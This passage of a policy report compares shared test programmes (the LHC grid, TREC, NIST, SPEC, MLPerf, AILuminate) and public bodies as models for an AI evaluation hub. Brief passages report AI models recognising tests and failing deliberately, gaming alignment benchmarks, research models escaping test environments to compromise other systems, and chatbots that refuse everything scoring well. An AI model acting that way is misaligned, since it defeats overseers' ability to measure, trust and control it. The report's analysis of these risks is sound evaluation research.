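Even this field, with its long experience of common tests, is fragmented, according to Stolovitzky in Conscience's *Introducing BEACON* (2026), which announced a consortium of CASP, DREAM and three other organisations that February. The members keep their own contests but plan a joint platform for running challenges and a think tank to make their methods more consistent. Conscience, a Canadian non-profit, coordinates the work. BEACON is too new to show whether such a consortium works. It began with an appeal for industry support, which could help with funding problems like CASP's but might make the assessors dependent on companies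 whose models they test.

### The LHC computing grid

Governments approved the LHC in the 1990s without funding the computing it would need (Cass 2024, *How WLCG secures network capacity*). No single centre would pay for it all, so the participants agreed to share the cost. By 2023, the resulting Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) had 165 sites in 42 countries and over a million processor cores.

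WLCG divides its sites into tiers. CERN is Tier 0, and it stores and distributes the main data together with the large national centres in Tier 1. The more numerous Tier 2 centres do much of the remaining processing and analysis. An agreement sets minimum service levels for each tier, and sites generally exceed their availability targets, according to WLCG's 2023 strategy paper. A physicist can send a job to the grid without arranging access to each machine.

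The sites' machines differ, so physicists regularly have to check that the type of processor doesn't affect their results. AI evaluators who spread a benchmark over several sites could make a similar check by occasionally running the same model on the same tasks at every site. The work would be easy to divide, since most benchmark tasks, like most LHC computing jobs, don't depend on one another.

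Each country's funding agency signs the WLCG agreement and promises an amount of computing every year. As a guideline, a country's share of an experiment's computing should match its share of the authors on the experiment's papers. WLCG can't enforce the promises, but the countries have kept them, probably because their own physicists would suffer if they didn't. Budgets have stayed flat, and cheaper hardware has allowed about 15% more capacity each year, which doubles the total in five years. That pace suits a planned physics programme but might be far too slow for AI evaluation, where the cost of testing an agent can jump with a single new model.

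*WLCG MoU Annexes* (Jones, 2022) describes the boards that run the grid. All parties belong to the Collaboration Board, while an Overview Board with members from the experiments and the funders deals with conflicts. Each country has one vote on the board that discusses the grid's practical operation, however many centres the country has. A similar rule in an AI hub would stop a company from gaining votes by opening more test sites.

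The agreement itself dates from around 2004 and is very hard to change. Jones calls it almost a "sacred text", because everybody would have to sign a new version again. The details are in annexes, which the members can change more easily. They are supposed to review the annexes every year, but in 2022 these still included a schedule for 2006 to 2008. The members approved several new annexes in 2024, and Meinhard (2024), in *Collaboration Board Meeting*, notes that the members had to avoid any change that would affect the main text. An AI hub would do well to keep its signed agreement short and put fast-changing details, such as software versions and time limits, in annexes.

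Another reason technical change is slow is that many separate sites have to keep working while it happens. WLCG's strategy paper mentions a new login system that takes several years to introduce. It also notes that much of the software the grid depends on comes from institutes that contribute without any formal agreement. If one of them stopped contributing, the others might have no right to demand that it continue.

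The grid is the best evidence that independent centres can run common software reliably for decades. But its members trust each other partly because none of them gains from a wrong result. A physics department that falsified its share of the data would damage an experiment its own researchers work on. An AI developer that ran part of a benchmark on its own machines could profit from a false score, so a hub would have to repeat some runs elsewhere.

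The grid also doesn't have to keep test questions secret from the people who run it. Suppose each site that holds a secret test has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. With three sites, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 3%. With 165 sites, it is about 81%. A large federation of test centres would therefore suit public benchmarks much better than secret ones, which a hub should keep at a few sites.

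## What do shared test programmes in computing show?

Computing had shared test programmes long before today's AI agents. The US standards institute NIST has compared text search systems since 1992, and it also runs face recognition software on photographs that the developers never see. Two industry consortia, SPEC and MLCommons, set the rules for how manufacturers measure the speed of their computers. These programmes combine common rules and formats with a governing body, as a hub would, but most test something much narrower than a general-purpose model.

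### TREC and pooling

Around 1990, text search researchers couldn't easily compare their systems. The largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, far fewer than a real system had to search. The US defence research agency DARPA funded Donna Harman of NIST to build a much bigger one, and Harman persuaded the agency to share it. This led to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), whose first round had 25 groups and about 750,000 documents.

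Each group in TREC gets the same documents and queries, runs its own system and sends NIST a ranked list of documents for each query. To score the lists, NIST needs to know which documents are relevant, but checking every document against 50 queries would take 37.5 million judgements. NIST therefore uses pooling. It merges the top documents from every group's list, removes duplicates and has a person judge only this pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

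Suppose systems A, B and C each return three documents for a query, and system D arrives a year later:

| System | Documents returned | Official score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| B | 2, 4, 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 5, 2, 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| D | 2, 6, 7 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The pool contains documents 1 to 5, so the assessor reads five documents instead of nine and finds that 1, 2 and 4 are relevant. Document 6 is relevant too, but nobody has read it, so D loses a point. Pooling is therefore unfair to a new system that finds what the older ones missed. Real pools reduce this problem because they typically include the top 100 documents from many systems. Researchers can also estimate the bias by removing the documents that only one group found and rescoring that group.

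As in CASP, the answer key doesn't exist when the groups submit their results, so nobody can train on it. Afterwards the collection becomes public. Researchers could run each year's system on the 1992 collection to measure progress, and one team found that its system improved by 20 to 25% a year. Contamination would make such comparisons much harder with language models.

### What TREC returned

NIST hired the research institute RTI International to find out whether TREC had been worth the money. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) estimated that each dollar spent on TREC produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for researchers.

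They asked researchers directly how much value they had received, a method called contingent valuation. Of the 404 people who answered, 93 worked in the United States, the country that the estimate covers. The lower figure counts only the benefits that respondents reported, and the higher one extrapolates to organisations that did not answer. These are the totals for 1991 to 2009, discounted at 7% a year to their value in 1991:

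| | Respondents only | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Return per dollar | $3.35 | $5.07 |

The estimate leaves out people who only use search engines, which probably makes it too low. Other features probably make it too high. Rowe and colleagues assumed that nobody else would have started a similar programme, although they acknowledge that another government agency might eventually have done so. Nearly all the respondents used TREC, and they may have overvalued it because they liked it. But even if they overstated the benefits threefold, the lower estimate would still slightly exceed the costs.

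TREC was also cheap, partly because the participants ran their own systems. NIST and its partners spent about $29 million in 2009 dollars over 19 years, or $1.5 million a year. Of the American respondents, 47% had used the collections for tasks that TREC never covered. Researchers might similarly reuse an AI hub's item-level results for work outside the hub's own evaluations.

TREC later lost influence in web search. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told RTI that TREC had not kept up with the document collections that search companies used from the early 2000s. An AI hub could similarly fall behind if companies' own tests became much larger or more realistic than the public ones.

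### Face recognition in a sealed room

In NIST's face recognition tests, developers submit their software to NIST, which runs it on images it holds. Each developer compiles its algorithm into a library, a file that other programs can use but people can't easily read. For the 2012 test, the library had to run under Linux and work with a set of calls that NIST had defined in the programming language C++. In a later prize challenge with the US intelligence research agency IARPA, NIST ran the entries on "images sequestered at NIST". One task was to find faces from surveillance videos in galleries of up to 691,000 portraits. NIST has since divided the programme into one track for recognising faces and another for analysing images of them, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals.

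This arrangement keeps the photographs secret from the developer, who can't train on them, and the source code secret from NIST. NIST can reuse the images because no developer has seen them, whereas PeerBench can't reuse the tests it has published.

As with PeerBench, the evaluator has to stop developers from entering many slightly different versions and keeping the best score. Sealed execution makes scores hard to fake, but companies can still advertise whichever comparison flatters them most. ROC (2025), for example, promoted its software as the leading American-made product in NIST's test, a narrower claim than being the best overall.

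Very large models are harder to test in this way, partly because of their size. A face recognition library can run on an ordinary server, but DeepSeek V3, an open model, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold, and running the model takes further memory. A government could afford the chips, but it would also have to install the developer's serving software and safety filters and keep them up to date. The developer of a closed model would also have to hand over the weights.

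Agents that have to search the web create another difficulty, because their search terms can reveal the task. Face recognition software needs no internet connection, so it can't send the images out. The evaluator could give an agent saved copies of some websites, but the test would be less realistic. For now, NIST's method suits open models and self-contained tasks best. Closed models would need a secure site that their developers trust.

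### SPEC and tuning for the test

Computer makers founded SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, in 1988 because they had no accepted way to compare the speed of their machines. SPEC supplies a suite of real programs, such as compilers and physics simulations. Manufacturers run the suite themselves and publish the scores with a detailed description of the hardware, software and settings.

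SPEC's processor suite has two sets of run rules. For a "base" score, a manufacturer must use the same compiler settings for all programs in the same language, while for a "peak" score it can tune the settings for each program. The base score suits someone with little time for tuning, and the peak score shows what an expert might achieve.

These rules didn't prevent tuning for the test. In early 2024 SPEC ruled that some versions of Intel's compiler contained an optimisation that relied on advance knowledge of one program in the suite and its data, and that would have helped few other programs. SPEC marked about 2,600 published results as non-compliant, some of them years old.

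AI developers can do something similar by training a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. This would probably be harder to prove. An expert can examine what a compiler does to a program, but outsiders seldom see a closed model's training data, and the effect may be spread across billions of weights.

### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf applies this kind of testing to AI hardware and software. Its tests began in 2018, and the non-profit consortium MLCommons now runs them. The consortium reports that by March 2026 it had more than 125 member organisations and had published over 90,000 results (MLCommons, 2026).

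MLPerf mainly measures speed, not the ability of models. In its training tests, every competitor trains a model until it reaches a fixed level of quality, and the score is the time this takes. In one older test, an image classifier had to reach 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The target prevents manufacturers from getting a faster time by training a worse model.

MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes two divisions. In the closed division, participants must use the same model as the reference version, so the results mainly compare hardware and software. In the open division, participants may use a different model, which leaves room for new ideas but makes their results harder to compare. MLCommons also labels each system by whether customers can already buy or rent it, will be able to soon, or may never be able to.

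Even the closed division allows some tuning. David Kanter, who heads MLPerf, explained in 2021 that competitors could change only listed training settings, and only to permitted values. After the deadline, they could copy settings from a rival's entry and resubmit their results. This reduces the advantage a company gets from finding better settings for the same model.

Training times vary by chance, so each competitor repeats the test, drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. If five runs take 96, 100, 102, 104 and 130 minutes, the result is 102 minutes. MLCommons estimates that the result still has an error of very roughly 5% on most tests and 2.5% on those with images. Two systems whose times differ by 3% may therefore be equally fast.

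### Competitors as reviewers

MLPerf's competitors review each other's entries. The 2024 version of MLPerf's review rules sets out a schedule of about four weeks:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Submission | Competitors hand in code, logs and system descriptions. Half an hour later, they get a summary of everyone's results. |
| Week 1 | They examine the entries and file objections. The results of audits are due. |
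| Week 2 | The review committee hears replies and decides on the objections. |
| Week 3 | Competitors correct their entries or withdraw them. |
| Week 4 | MLCommons publishes the results. |

The committee tries to reach agreement. If it can't, it votes, with one vote for each competing organisation. Members can vote on objections to their own entries, which the rules call a "balance of interests" because their rivals vote too. Officials who haven't entered a system vote only when there is a tie. If none of them can or will vote, a random number generator breaks the tie.

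Rivals have the knowledge and motive to find faults, and MLCommons doesn't have to pay them. But the committee's discussions and specific decisions are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the committee was too lenient. A company can also withdraw after seeing how its rivals did. This is a form of the selective reporting that Wohnig and colleagues want to prevent.

Other checks don't depend on rivals. In the inference tests, which measure how fast a system runs a finished model, competitors get the random numbers that set the order of the queries only about a week before the deadline. They also run compliance tests, one of which checks whether a system stores answers to repeated questions instead of computing them again. An auditor examines a selected system and tries to reproduce its result. MLCommons sometimes changes or invalidates results after publication and records this in a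 public log.

### Who takes part, and who writes the rules?

Participation in the main data-centre tests has been fairly steady. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) give the figures for 2025. Those for 2026 come from Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, and from MLCommons (2026):

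| Round | Date | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Inference v5.1 | September 2025 | 27 |
| Training v5.1 | November 2025 | 20 |
| Inference v6.0 | April 2026 | 24 |
| Training v6.0 | June 2026 | 24 |

Kanter called the April figure a record, although the September round had three more organisations. One of the 20 entrants in November 2025 was a pair of companies that had also entered separately.

These totals hide large gaps, because companies choose which tests to enter. *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, by taekim, reports that in April NVIDIA's platform was the only one with results for every model, and that Google didn't enter its current AI chip. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* adds that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios, so their results were only partly comparable. In November's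 training round, NVIDIA was again the only one to cover every test, according to Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026). A buyer comparing two companies' chips may therefore find no test that both companies entered under the same conditions.

Members also influence which tests exist. A working group chooses the subject areas and can add at most two benchmarks per round. Its members build each benchmark, and an advisory board usually has to approve it. Under the planned timetable, the model is fixed about 20 weeks before the submission date. Companies need some of this time to adapt their software, but they can also use it to tune their systems for that model. Such tuning is less harmful when the model is popular, since customers who use it also benefit.

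The 24 voters' interests are also less evenly balanced than their number suggests. Many entrants, such as Dell and Supermicro, build servers with chips from NVIDIA or AMD, so they may not want to embarrass an important supplier. Buyers who don't enter a system have no vote in the review, though MLCommons invites some to advise on MLPerf Endpoints, its newest suite. Only members and official test partners can submit results for review. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow anyone else to publish a score but require them to call it unverified.

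### Faster results and less review

MLPerf's half-yearly rounds are slow for an industry that releases major models every few weeks. In 2026 MLCommons introduced MLPerf Endpoints, which measures a running model through its online interface and lets companies submit results at any time.

The first full version uses records of coding and business tasks done by agents. NVIDIA (2026) explains that the test compares the model's tool calls with reference values, while a separate run of SWE-bench Verified checks whether faster serving has made the model worse at completing tasks. This is sensible because some ways of speeding up a model also change its answers.

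NVIDIA used the new test to announce that its Vera Rubin system produces over ten times as much text per unit of power as the older GB300. It compared these two runs of the open model Kimi K3:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Operating power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
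| Status | Provisional | Verified |

The ratio is about 11, but it compares a reviewed result with one that was still awaiting review. NVIDIA disclosed this in a footnote. An AI hub with continuous submissions would probably face the same pressure to publish results before review, because developers want scores on the day they release a model. It could clearly mark new scores as provisional, although a later correction might get much less attention than the original announcement.

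MLCommons' way of displaying results is easier to recommend. Systems get slower for each user as more people use them, so MLPerf Endpoints shows results measured at several levels of use instead of one peak speed. It doesn't draw a smooth line between these points, since that could suggest performance nobody has measured. An evaluation hub could likewise show agents' scores at several spending limits.

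### AILuminate's hidden prompts

MLCommons moved from measuring speed to measuring safety with AILuminate. The first full version, from December 2024, tests how chatbots respond to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and child sexual exploitation. MLCommons uses about 12,000 hidden prompts for official scores and has a separate practice set for developers. It uses a group of specially trained language models to check whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules.

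The system then gets one of five grades. Most of these depend on how it compares with a reference built from openly available models. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts, the grades are:

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below a fixed limit of 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Close to the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
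| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

A "good" grade therefore means that a chatbot is about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference, the same chatbot could get a lower grade.

Errors by the automatic judges also limit what the top grade can show. A chatbot graded "excellent" must give fewer than 12 unsafe answers to 12,000 prompts. If the judges wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200, a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to give 60 unsafe answers. The judges can also miss unsafe answers.

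The first version also tested only single prompts, although people may get a chatbot to misbehave over a longer conversation. A chatbot that refused every request would have scored very well, because the benchmark did not penalise needless refusals. As with PeerBench, developers that run their own models receive the hidden prompts during the test.

MLCommons has since addressed some of these gaps. In October 2025 it released a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. MLCommons (2025) tested 39 models and found that every one was less safe under these attacks than under ordinary testing. MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* now also lists AILuminate tests for agents and for models that handle several types of media.

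### Rating benchmarks without running them

MLCommons also has a catalogue of scientific machine learning benchmarks, in fields such as physics, chemistry and climate science. Anyone can propose a benchmark, and the consortium's science working group reviews it. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a rating from 0 to 5 in each of six categories: software, task description, data, metrics, reference solution and documentation. A benchmark that averages at least 4.5 earns an official endorsement.

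This takes little effort and can find benchmarks with missing code or vague instructions, but a benchmark with a serious fault can still get a high average. For metrics, a benchmark gets up to three points if they are clearly defined and up to two if they capture how well a solution performs. A benchmark whose metrics are perfectly defined but don't capture performance at all would get 3 for metrics. With 5 in every other category, its average would be 28/6, or about 4.7. MLCommons could then endorse it even though its scores don't measure what they should. A minimum rating in every category would prevent this.

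### What would work for models and agents?

An evaluation hub could easily adapt MLPerf's two divisions. In a closed division, every model would use the same scaffold, tools and spending limit, while in an open division each developer could use its own. The two divisions would give the same two comparisons that Shi and colleagues get by running each model in two scaffolds, and readers would know which comparison they were seeing.

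Pooling could help with tasks for which nobody knows all the right answers. Suppose several agents look for security flaws in a large program. Experts could merge the agents' lists, remove duplicates and check only the reported flaws. The hub would have to keep updating the list, or it would penalise a better agent for finding something new. Pooling would save little work on essays or software designs, because every answer is different and the experts would have to read them all.

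Review by competitors is harder to transfer to an AI evaluation hub. MLPerf's entrants show each other their code and logs, but AI companies may not want rivals to read their agents' full transcripts, because these could reveal how a scaffold works or help train a competing model. A neutral reviewer could read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, but the hub would have to pay for work that MLPerf's entrants do for free.

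The balance of interests also depends on what the test measures. If one company exaggerates its coding score, its rivals lose customers and have reason to object. But all the developers might prefer an easy safety test, because poor results could bring stricter regulation for the whole industry. A vote among developers would then offer little protection against an easy test, so people who don't sell models should have a say in setting the pass mark.

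## Who could run a hub, and what have public bodies built?

The host of a hub would need independence from AI developers, access to their models and money that lasts. A standards institute, a network of government institutes, a non-profit foundation or a company could take on the job, and each has different weaknesses:

| | Standards institute | Network of government institutes | Non-profit foundation | Company platform |
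|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | NIST | The International Network | Eclipse Foundation | Hugging Face |
| Independence from developers | High, but open to political pressure | High, though members may favour companies at home | Depends on its members and donors | Low if it sells models or services to developers |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | Some members have it, by agreement | None unless developers offer it | Only its own, unless others offer theirs |
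| Power over developers | None | None as a group | None | Can set terms for its own site |
| Funding | One government | Each member's government | Fees, grants and donations | Company revenue |
| Permanence | Long record, changing priorities | Members can lose interest | Can outlast its founders if donors keep paying | Ends if the business changes course |

None of the four can force a developer to hand over a model, so access depends on goodwill. The UK's AI Security Institute has obtained the most access. It has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release, and has evaluated more than 30 leading models, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. But it can't impose decisions on companies or governments. A developer that disliked its findings could presumably stop cooperating, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good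 terms with the companies it tests.

Other evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the US government's own centre, lack the time and access for rigorous tests, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper about models that recognise when someone is testing them.

Government institutes also have national security information that companies and foundations don't. This matters for testing whether a model could help build a weapon, but a foundation could run ordinary coding benchmarks just as well.

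Better technology may reduce the need for trust. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as a way to build trust in private benchmarks through cryptographically secure environments. If this works, an evaluator could test a model without showing its questions to the developer or seeing the model's weights. PeerBench's prototype can't do that. Google DeepMind is an awkward owner for such a system because it competes on the same benchmarks, though others could copy the method.

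### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first best practice document.

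Members sometimes test models together. NIST lists a preliminary assessment by the British and American institutes of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The model is open, so each institute could get a copy without the developer's permission. Joint tests of closed models would be harder to arrange, since the developer would have to approve both testers.

The best practice document gives outside evaluators a fairly detailed procedure:

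| Stage | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Planning | State the purpose of the test, define the ability it should measure and inspect some questions by hand |
| Tuning | Adjust prompts and settings on questions that won't count towards the final score |
| Running | Start with a small subset, then record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings |
| Scoring | Compare an automatic judge's scores with human judgements on a sample |
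| Reporting | Give a margin of error and mention any signs that the model recognised the test |

The tuning rule prevents the common mistake of tuning prompts and reporting scores on the same questions. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score this way will overestimate the model, because some of the improvement is luck. The Network therefore recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score.

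This makes scores more trustworthy but can make them less comparable. If a benchmark has no official division, each evaluator creates their own. Suppose a model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly and always gives the same answers. If two evaluators each pick 125 questions at random for the final score, their results will differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time, even though both followed the guidance. A hub could remove this difference by publishing one division that everybody uses.

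The Network also advises evaluators to compare early results with published ones, because a large gap may reveal a set-up fault like the one that left Pythia's answers empty.

The document leaves out the tests that are hardest to standardise, including tests of agents and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also doesn't cover the design of new tests or the interpretation of results. The members plan to turn to agents next. France's institute has suggested that evaluators with little money set priorities by first asking which decision a test will inform, then running a light version to see whether a full one is worthwhile.

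### NIST's drafts and its hidden tests

The Network based its guidance partly on NIST AI 800-2, NIST's draft voluntary guide to benchmark practice. The Network's document still linked to that first draft in July, after the comment period had closed. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

In one of the comments, Princeton researchers argued that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a main objective. An evaluator could follow good practice on prompts, logs and statistics and still mislead customers by publishing the TAU-bench agent's 60% success rate on a single run but omitting its 25% across eight runs.

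NIST's AI centre, now called CAISSI, has kept producing drafts. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) appeared on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses in many places instead of "AI". An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a system than without it, for example with an ordinary internet search instead. The Network's document excludes these studies, so the new draft could fill that gap.

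The centre also works with companies on new tests. In October Scale AI published DualChem, which is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre.

Another part of NIST runs something much closer to a hub, a programme of tests on unseen data called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to the *AITE Overview*, NIST supplies common data, metrics and scoring in a closed environment. Anyone who accepts the rules can enter a model that works with the programme's interface, and NIST publishes the results. It protects the models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

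AITE combines a common interface, an execution environment and a set of rules under one public body, but it is still small. The first three tasks involve image analysis, and the initial phase accepts only a limited number of outside models, according to PYMNTS. NIST eventually wants to have hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas, and to include leading commercial models. Participation is voluntary, so the developers with the most to lose from an independent score can decline to enter.

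### What should evaluators publish?

Canada's contribution to the Network's work concerns reporting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be open by default. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose and method of a test, identify the model and its settings, state the limits of the results and disclose conflicts of interest.

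They should withhold dangerous datasets, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and enough of the test questions to prevent contamination. How much they should share also depends on the audience. A developer may need the exact prompt that got past its model's safeguards, while the public needs only a general description of the method.

ISED recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model's score of 87% therefore isn't good evidence that it is better.

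However, two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 90. Their intervals, roughly 71% to 87% and 83% to 94%, overlap. But if B correctly answered every question that A did and ten more, their results differed on only ten questions, and B was right on all ten. Equally good models would produce a result this one-sided only about 0.2% of the time. This comparison requires item-level results, so either the evaluators must publish them or a trusted body must hold them and do the calculation.

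ISED suggests that impartial organisations, including the Network's members, keep the hidden questions and run the tests that use them. That would give the Network one of a hub's main jobs. ISED also warns that very rigid reporting rules could encourage developers to game them, so it prefers flexible templates to a single form.

The UK institute has gone further towards a shared format by working with the EvalEval Coalition on reproducible results. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes this work.

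### Which rules bind anyone?

Most of these documents are advice that evaluators may ignore. Legal duties come from a few other places, and they apply mainly to developers:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The Network's, NIST's and Canada's guidance | Nobody | Good practice in running and reporting tests |
| White House testing framework | Companies that volunteer | Tests of hacking ability, with details undisclosed |
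| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Sound, reproducible evaluations and access for outside evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2028 | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Independent audits with public summaries |

The European Union has the strongest rules. Its AI Act is binding law, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show they comply. Under the Code, evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result comes from the model's abilities and not from a fault in the set-up. It has external validity if the result holds outside the test, and is reproducible if somebody else can repeat it and get a similar result.

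These demands could improve records without making scores comparable. If two developers each ran a sound, repeatable test with their own benchmark and scaffold, both tests would satisfy the three criteria, but nobody could tell from the scores which model was riskier.

Signatories must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026).

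The EU's enforcement powers were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. They let the Commission's AI Office demand documents, run its own technical evaluations and restrict a model's sale in Europe. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This summary comes from LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells evaluations and would benefit from strict enforcement. A hub would need a duty to run the same evaluations on every model, not just the power to run evaluations.

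An Illinois law will require audits of whether developers meet their obligations. Auditors could check this mainly by reading documents and interviewing staff, as METR did for Mythos 5.1, so the law may create more work for auditors than for a shared testing facility. The non-profit AVERI, which endorsed the bill, wants auditors to have deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish.

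The US federal government has chosen voluntary tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed its framework weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The White House didn't publish the framework, its metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that the government later declined to release key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

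Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public test of hacking ability could help attackers and contaminate future models. But other evaluators can't adopt metrics they haven't seen, or check whether the government applies them equally to every company. Jake Taylor, who set up NIST's AI centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants safety benchmarks to be public and easy to interpret. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI's abilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them, and calls for standardised public testing tools. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the metrics and, as AILuminate does, keep practice questions separate from hidden ones.

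Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and government purchasing already provides the authority for more rigorous evaluation. Agencies could, for instance, buy only models with evaluation results in a common format. This would put pressure on companies that sell to the government, but a developer with few government customers could ignore it.

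### PanEval, a foundation's attempt

The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, has tried to build a European evaluation service. It announced PanEval in early 2026 as an "evaluation-as-a-service" platform that would test models for accuracy, safety, robustness and bias. PanEval builds on FlagEval, a system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but has separate code that its developers can adapt to European languages and law.

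Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval* promises that no single organisation will control the project and that companies, academics and independent programmers can contribute on equal terms. This means nobody can buy the project and change its rules, which is a risk with a company platform. The separate code also protects European users if the Chinese project, FlagEval, changes direction. But the two versions can diverge, and the same model might then get different scores on each, much as LLaMA 65B did on three versions of MMLU.

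There is little evidence of how many people use PanEval. The announcement lists no customers, tested models, budget or regulators that accept its results. A foundation can provide neutral ownership fairly easily, but it also has to persuade developers to submit models and somebody to pay for the computing. MLCommons has managed this partly because hardware makers want to advertise their MLPerf scores. PanEval is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, so its prospects probably depend on whether the AI Office treats its results as useful evidence.

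### Why access is not evidence

Much of the policy debate concerns how to get evaluators access to AI companies. Major companies have committed to giving outsiders access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses the need for somebody to make sure that the results are useful.

Suppose an evaluator with full access to a model asks it 100 times to carry out a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 3%, it would still fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can't confidently rule out a rate of that size. At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The failures are also weak evidence of what the model could do with a better scaffold, more time or a prompt that the evaluator didn't think of, and they are even weaker evidence if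 the model recognised the test and failed deliberately.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating safety evaluations like other scientific experiments. Readers should ask what the evaluator measured and which claims the measurement supports. In the paper's example, the evidence supports a claim about one scaffold and a fixed number of attempts, but not the claim that the model is safe to release.

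Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing and verifying is premature because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could test. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks, which test whether it behaves as its developers intend, only because training taught it to game them.

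This objection is strong against a hub that would certify models as safe, but weaker against one that compares coding or science scores. Coding and science tests have problems too, but researchers largely agree on what counts as a solved task. For risks that nobody knows how to measure, a common official score might do harm by discouraging the search for better methods. A hub could instead publish several groups' methods and results side by side until one method was shown to work.

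Outside evaluators still need better access. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, discusses the 2026 incidents in which research models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed the incidents, but outsiders had no way to discover or reproduce what had happened.

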